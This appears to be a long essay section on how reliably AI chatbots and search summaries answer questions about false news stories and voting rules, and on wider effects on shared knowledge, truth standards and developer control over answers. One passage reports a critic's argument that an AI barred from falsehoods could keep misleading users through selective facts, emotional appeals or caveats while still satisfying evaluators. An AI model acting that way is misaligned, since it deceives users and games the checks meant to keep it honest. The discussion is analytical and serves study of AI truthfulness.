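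NPR counted an answer as a debunking if it challenged the false story at the beginning, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer that did none of these as a complete failure, and one that did only some as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

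NPR compared chatbots with search engines by how often each failed to challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often. The test was fairly lenient towards search engines, because a results page passed if it contained one relevant link that did not simply repeat the story, and a real reader might click on a different link.

The AI summaries did worse than both. They debunked the stories in most cases, but left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. Google's summaries mostly got the answer right, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed, although Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions. According to Eddy's figures, summaries reach far more people than chatbots do, despite being less reliable.

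Google objected that questions like these are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The first point is reasonable, so the failure rate does not measure how often everyday answers are wrong. Whether the context and links help depends on how people read the answers. When the researchers asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that official confirmation was missing. NPR did not count this as a debunking.

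Refusals further complicate the scoring. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A reader who gets no answer stays uninformed but does not gain a new false belief.

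### Answers to American voters

Before the November 2026 midterms, several organisations tested chatbots on questions about how, when and for whom a person can vote. The most detailed of these audits is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. In June, the researchers collected 2,400 answers from six models by asking 20 questions about each of ten states in both English and Spanish. Fifteen were questions any voter might ask. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims, such as those about voting machines or ballots cast by noncitizens.

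On the ordinary questions in English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, the overall figure was 55%, mostly because the answers omitted more.

Many of the errors came from rules that had changed. Each of the six models answered, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot merely because the voter had misdated the envelope or left it undated. A court had ruled against this in 2025. Five of the six gave Arizona voters' deadline for fixing a signature problem as five business days after the election, but the law for 2026 allowed five calendar days.

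A model could also leave out a rule that it could explain when asked directly, and voters who do not know about a rule are unlikely to ask. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without one if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number and only four mentioned the exception.

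De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, so the error rates they found are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They also ran each question only once, and they tested five of the six models through developers' interfaces instead of the apps that voters use.

Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to produce voter guides for addresses in every county in the United States, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. Of these guides, 48% did not say which congressional district the address was in. Of the guides that did, 22% named the wrong one, so roughly 11% of all the guides gave the wrong House race. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, called the 48% figure a "48-percent error rate", but those guides left out the district rather than naming the wrong one. ChatGPT, Google's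 AI Mode and Perplexity had the fewest wrong districts mainly because they usually named none.

Some of the errors came from other AI systems. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small website that labelled much of its content as AI-generated. The man who ran the site was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, and corrected the mistake. Evans and colleagues worried about a similar second-hand route, but in this case a chatbot, rather than a person, picked up the false claim and repeated it.

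Three more audits show how much the headline figure depends on what the auditors count:

- The nonpartisan States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions in six states. Its report, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026), covers two rounds, one in late 2025 and one in early 2026.
- Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, is testing seven AI products on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, covered the study for NPR, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the October figures from her story.
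- The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Dewey Square Group | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
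| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, ordinary questions in English | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, ordinary questions in English | Outdated, wrong or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

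The 0% error rate in the first row is an improvement on the first round, when the rate was 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT. But the States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of its answers about races for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers. A truthfulness standard that counted only false statements would not count these omissions as errors.

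Accuracy also varies by chatbot. In the Dewey Square Group study, Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### From wrong answers to wrong beliefs

The results of the trials and the audits are compatible, partly because they covered different subjects. Luettgau and colleagues used issues that journalists and scientists have written about for years. But if a state changed a deadline last spring, the new date may appear on only one official page, while older pages still give the previous date.

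In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, the same six models refuted 91% of the false or misleading claims in the English leading questions, but only 71% of their answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Fact-checkers had already dealt with most of the claims behind the leading questions, so the models had good material to draw on. They did worse when they had less. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. NPR's results fit this pattern, since its false stories were at most several months old and chatbots debunked about three quarters of them, though the scoring differed and the figures are only roughly comparable.

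A chatbot's error rate is also a poor guide to its effect on beliefs unless we know what people would have believed without it. In a hypothetical example, 60 out of 100 voters know the registration deadline. All 100 ask a chatbot that is right 88% of the time, which would be a bad result in an audit, and all of them believe it. It corrects about 35 of the 40 who were mistaken and misleads about 7 of the 60 who were right, so the number who know the deadline rises from 60 to 88.

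If the same voters would otherwise have looked at the state's election website, and nearly all of them would have found the right date there, the chatbot leaves about 12 of them with a wrong date they would not have had. Luettgau and colleagues and NPR both compared chatbots with another way of finding out, but the voting audits mostly compared them with a perfect answer. A perfect answer is a sensible standard for voting rules because an official source usually has it, and because someone who misses a deadline loses her vote even if the average voter has become better informed.

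The example assumes that everyone believes the chatbot, and none of these audits measured how many people do. Some readers will take the time to check, and most of the voter guides in the Post's test included a warning or a link to an official tool. But the warning often appeared below hundreds of words of confident detail. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington whom Schaul and Duncan interviewed, doubts that such disclaimers have much effect, because people seeking voting information are not going to the official sources.

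Users may find it easier to ask a chatbot again than to check its answer elsewhere. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the same university, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer when the user asks it to look at the evidence and sources a second time. His advice, which is based on experience rather than a controlled test, resembles a simple form of the "truthfulness amplification" that Evans and colleagues proposed.

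Giving chatbots better sources may help more, because it doesn't depend on users being cautious. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment from the 2024 election with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Some used an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and the rest used whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide chose candidates who more closely matched their own policy preferences. This outcome is closer to what matters than an accuracy score, but the guide was designed for this purpose, so the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

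The large developers have begun to copy this approach. OpenAI said in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT would show voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works starting in the autumn, and Anthropic announced a similar arrangement for Claude. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers too early to capture the full effect. Schaul and Duncan tested later and still found serious errors in both companies' voter guides.

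## Effects on society as a whole, and who decides what is true

The experiments and audits described so far concern what one person believes, or would read, after asking one chatbot. How much a society knows also depends on how its members' beliefs are connected. People repeat claims to one another, many may rely on the same few AI systems, and they may stop checking claims or discovering things for themselves.

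Suppose that 101 people each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they use different sources that make independent errors, the majority will almost never be wrong. If they all rely on the same AI system, which is right 80% of the time, the whole group is wrong on one question in five, and nobody in it can correct the others. Each person is equally accurate in both cases, so a society's collective judgment can get worse without any change that a survey of individuals would detect. However, real groups seldom pool their answers this neatly, and one very accurate system could serve people better than many poor sources.

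### A bot in a social network

Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, tested a chatbot as one of several sources that people read. The experiment ran from October to December 2024, around the US presidential election, with 1,265 participants in groups of 10 to 28. In each of three rounds, participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale and gave their reasons. They then read other responses and could change their rating. The control group read responses from three other participants, while the treatment group read two such responses and a message from a bot. Finally, everyone saw six responses and chose three of their authors to follow.

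The researchers built the bot on GPT-4o-mini and told it whether each statement was true. The bot drew on a database of more than 70,000 news articles and tailored its message to the reader's predicted preferences for news sources and style of argument.

Participants who had a bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for the control group. (The paper's text and charts show these figures, but one table swaps them.) About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once, and just over half of those followed it in every round.

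Proma and colleagues also report that the bot led people to follow more accurate humans. On a scale from 0 (most accurate) to 4, the humans whom the treatment group followed averaged 1.55, and those whom the control group followed averaged 2.02. However, the scoring method favours this result. If a participant followed the bot, the researchers left the bot out of the average. Otherwise, they left out the most accurate human. This always removed the most accurate human from the control group's average, but often not from the treatment group's. The bots may also have made the other participants more accurate, which would improve the score even if people chose whom to follow at random.

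The change in beliefs is firmer evidence, but it shows only what a bot can do when someone has given it the right answer. The experiment did not include a bot that argued for falsehoods, or an untailored bot to test whether tailoring helped. Costello and colleagues found that people are reluctant to post what a deceptive AI has told them, which gives some reason to think that a lying bot's claims would spread less than a truthful bot's.

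### Belief offloading

People have always relied on others for many of their beliefs. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI can take over more of this process than a reference book or a search engine does. They define belief offloading as using an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief, and set three conditions for it:

1. The person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI said.
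2. The person reasons from it or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and continues to guide what the person does in other situations.

In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She shops there for months and comes to see herself as a Waitrose shopper, although her own priorities would have led her to the cheaper Aldi. If she had asked the chatbot to compare prices and distances and then chosen for herself, she would have delegated only the research.

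One belief offloaded to an AI can lead to many more. Someone who lets an AI decide which newspapers are reliable will take further beliefs from those newspapers. Guingrich and colleagues suggest that offloading could affect a whole community even if only a minority are prone to it, because people pick up beliefs from those around them.

This argument is about what could happen, and the authors describe the size and direction of the effects as open empirical questions. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that single conversations often meet the third condition, since most of AI's effect on political opinions disappeared within months. The result could be different for a person who asks the same system every day. The definition covers true beliefs as well as false ones, so offloading could leave a society better informed if the system were reliable, but less able to notice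 when it was not.

### Many people, few systems

Reliance on AI is riskier for a society when most people use the same systems. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that a few language models are becoming a central channel for knowledge, and that this gives their owners influence over which subjects people think about as well as what they believe. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, because different companies' models can share an error. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit of voting information, all six models gave the same outdated rule about Pennsylvania's postal ballots in at least one language.

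AI systems also learn from text that other AI systems have influenced. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one system could report a made-up story about a failing company and others could repeat it. A reader would then find what looked like several independent sources.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback mathematically. In its model, each person starts with one piece of imperfect evidence about some quantity, then repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. The estimates converge, but usually to a value that gives some people's evidence too much weight. The ideal would be a simple average of all the original evidence.

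An AI system then joins the network and learns from a weighted average of people's current estimates. People give its output some weight when they update their own estimates. If the system updates slowly enough, some weightings of its training data bring the final consensus closer to the ideal across a range of possible societies. If it updates too quickly, no weighting does so reliably, because the system learns from beliefs it has just shaped and counts the same evidence repeatedly.

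Several specialised systems work better in the model than a single global one, because an error in one does not spread to the others. Replacing them with a global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. These results are theorems, and their relevance depends on the model's assumptions. Nobody in the model receives new evidence after the start, and the AI has no evidence of its own. The model's AI therefore cannot add information, as a chatbot does when it reads a new court ruling.

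### Knowledge collapse

People might also produce less knowledge because AI answers their questions so well. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, have built a formal model of this possibility. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. The main assumptions are:

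- A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, and knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
- When people work a problem out, they learn about their own case and also add a little to everyone's general knowledge. They ignore this second benefit when deciding how much effort to make.
- AI gives advice about the particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

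More accurate AI advice gives people less reason to work problems out themselves, so they contribute less new general knowledge to the community. As this shared knowledge shrinks, effort becomes even less rewarding, because knowing about one's own case is less useful without the general knowledge needed to interpret it. The next generation therefore makes less effort still.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is a measure of how precisely the community knows the general facts. It changes according to the equation

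1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + S

where E is the new information that people's effort adds and S is how much the world changes between periods. With S at 0.1, for example, an E of 5 keeps X steady at 5. If AI reduces E to 0.5 and it stays there, X settles at 2. A 90% fall in effort has cost 60% of the stock, which is a serious loss but not a collapse.

The stock collapses only if effort keeps falling as the stock shrinks. When the stock is already small, cutting it to a quarter halves the reward for effort. It also cuts the effort needed to maintain the stock to a sixteenth, because there is less to maintain. Whether the decline continues depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. At an elasticity of 4, halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth, which is just enough to maintain the smaller stock. At 5, effort falls to a thirty-second and the stock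 keeps shrinking towards zero. At 2, effort falls only to a quarter and the stock recovers.

In the model, when the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps it only if the AI's accuracy stays below a certain level. Above that level, every society ends with no general knowledge. When the elasticity is below 4, there is no collapse, but more accurate AI still leaves society with less general knowledge.

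The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises the model's recommended policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The cap applies to advice about particular cases. The model implies that better sharing of general knowledge always makes people better off, so a standard that made AI more reliable about general facts could help.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that the danger is credible but note that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. They also question the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's help in designing new proteins, and they show that if AI can generate some general knowledge without human effort, the stock of general knowledge would at worst fall to a low level rather than disappear. Kallel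 and El Louadi consider a cap on AI accuracy politically unrealistic and would rather invest in collecting and checking human knowledge.

The best data come from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This fits the model, since a programmer who asks a chatbot leaves no public answer for the next person. But some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company websites, and programmers may have used the time they saved to discover other things. The drop is therefore evidence that people contributed less to one public store of knowledge, but not that programmers as a whole know less.

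Two other models show a similar conflict between what is good for each user and what is good for everyone. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026), each person gains by using AI, but widespread use can fill the training data with AI output and make later AI models worse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses a remedy from related work, in which people work out the answer themselves whenever the AI's answer fails. This requires them to notice the failure, which listeners in the persuasion experiments rarely did.

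### What would make trust warranted

People who depend on AI for knowledge need good reasons to trust it. Marchal and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, propose three requirements. First, a system should demonstrate competence in each field where people rely on it, including the ability to tell established fact from speculation. Second, it should show its evidence and state what would prove it wrong, so that people can challenge its claims. Third, it should behave as a good human expert would, by avoiding falsehoods, admitting the limits of its knowledge, and changing its mind when the evidence changes.

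People trust human experts partly because experts face peer review and professional penalties. AI would need similar institutions, such as public records of corrections and libraries of reference material that people have checked. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) adds that people should keep responsibility for judging the evidence instead of treating AI as an oracle.

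These proposals rest on argument, and parts of them may be hard to carry out. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer, and that simply seeing an explanation can make users overconfident. They also want public bodies to decide how many errors are acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, which requires someone to judge what counts as an error.

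### The "Ministry of Truth" objection

Evans and colleagues recognised in 2021 that a body with this power might do harm. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would serve as precedents. If the body judged with the help of AI systems that had already passed its tests, those systems could repeat its mistakes for years. Honest judges can also be wrong. One commenter in the online discussion of the paper wrote that a 16th-century society using the same methods would have produced an AI that recommended leeches for a fever.

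The questioner who had suggested that people would soon learn to ignore AI nonsense also objected that prestigious "Ministries of Truth" might train AI to follow a party line and call the result truthful. The systems would then learn either to deceive people or to believe the party line, and official certification would lead more people to trust them. On this view, a corrupt standard is worse than none, because people would at least remain suspicious if there were no standard.

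The authors replied that standards could be voluntary, with developers and users choosing among competing evaluators. They also expected some regulation of deceptive AI in any case, so they thought it better to consider its form carefully. Many of the questions people ask, such as whether a doctor has experience in a particular specialty, have little to do with politics.

Evans and colleagues would protect unpopular views mainly by letting AI voice almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. For example, an AI could say that the official evaluators would probably reject a claim, and then explain why it thinks they are mistaken. Evans and colleagues treat a ban on even these caveated opinions as a warning sign that a standard has gone wrong. They also want evaluators to rely on evidence rather than precedent, so that evaluators can reverse their earlier rulings.

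Critics in the discussion doubted that these protections would be enough. The paper had offered Wikipedia, open-source software and prediction markets as models for evaluators that are hard to capture. One critic replied that people widely accuse Wikipedia of political bias, while software and prediction markets work best where people soon find out who was right. Others feared that each political camp would choose its own evaluator and its own AI. Partisans also disagree about which claims are controversial, so someone would have to decide that before applying the rule about caveats.

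Voluntary standards and competing evaluators make it harder for one government to control every answer. But they also reduce the standards' intended benefit, because truthful AI must be pervasive to improve democratic decisions. If citizens trust only the evaluator that shares their politics, the standards will do little to help them agree on facts.

### Rewarding what seems true

A second objection applies even if the evaluators are honest. A standard can only measure whether a statement satisfies the evaluators, not directly whether it is true, and developers will train their systems to satisfy the evaluators. One critic of the 2021 paper therefore proposed calling such systems "credible" rather than "truthful", so that a certificate would not overstate what the evaluators had established.

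The critic also argued that banning detectable falsehoods might only change how a system misleads people. A chess program far stronger than its opponent will win in another way if it may not give checkmate with its queen. An AI that gains by misleading users could similarly turn to stories, emotional appeals or selective facts, and the certificate would have made people more trusting. Even a caveat can mislead, because when a system that obviously knows a subject well says it has "no idea" whether the accepted view is right, the listener may conclude that the view is in doubt.

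The conspiracy experiments count against the strongest form of this objection. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much less persuasive in favour of conspiracy theories, so the remaining methods did not fully replace the falsehoods. But a system that developers had trained for months to persuade people within the rules, rather than just instructed, might find better substitutes for falsehoods.

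### Two cases of control over AI answers

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required US agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's stated purpose was to stop developers from sacrificing accuracy to ideology, and it cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

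Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, saw the order as an attempt to use government spending to impose the administration's own views. The order's first principle closely resembles what Evans and colleagues wanted. The risk of capture lies in the second, because the order treats the inclusion of concepts such as "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" as distortion. Researchers disagree about how far these concepts describe reality, and an evaluator following the evidence would not decide that in advance.

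The order covers only what the government buys, and it lets vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their models' instructions, so it is far from a Ministry of Truth. But a vendor that breaks the contract terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. Companies that sell similar models to everyone may find it easier to change them all than to change only the government's.

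Even without an official standard of truth, a developer can change what its chatbot says. Elon Musk's company xAI presents its chatbot Grok as truth-seeking. In early July 2025, xAI added instructions telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called its output dangerous. xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed a separate change to Grok's code, active for about 16 hours, that had made the chatbot echo users' extremist posts.

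Rejecting a public standard therefore leaves developers to decide what their systems treat as true, and they can change that decision overnight. In Grok's case, the posts were so extreme that the public noticed at once, and xAI had published the instructions. A company that made a subtler change to unpublished instructions could influence answers for much longer before outsiders found out.
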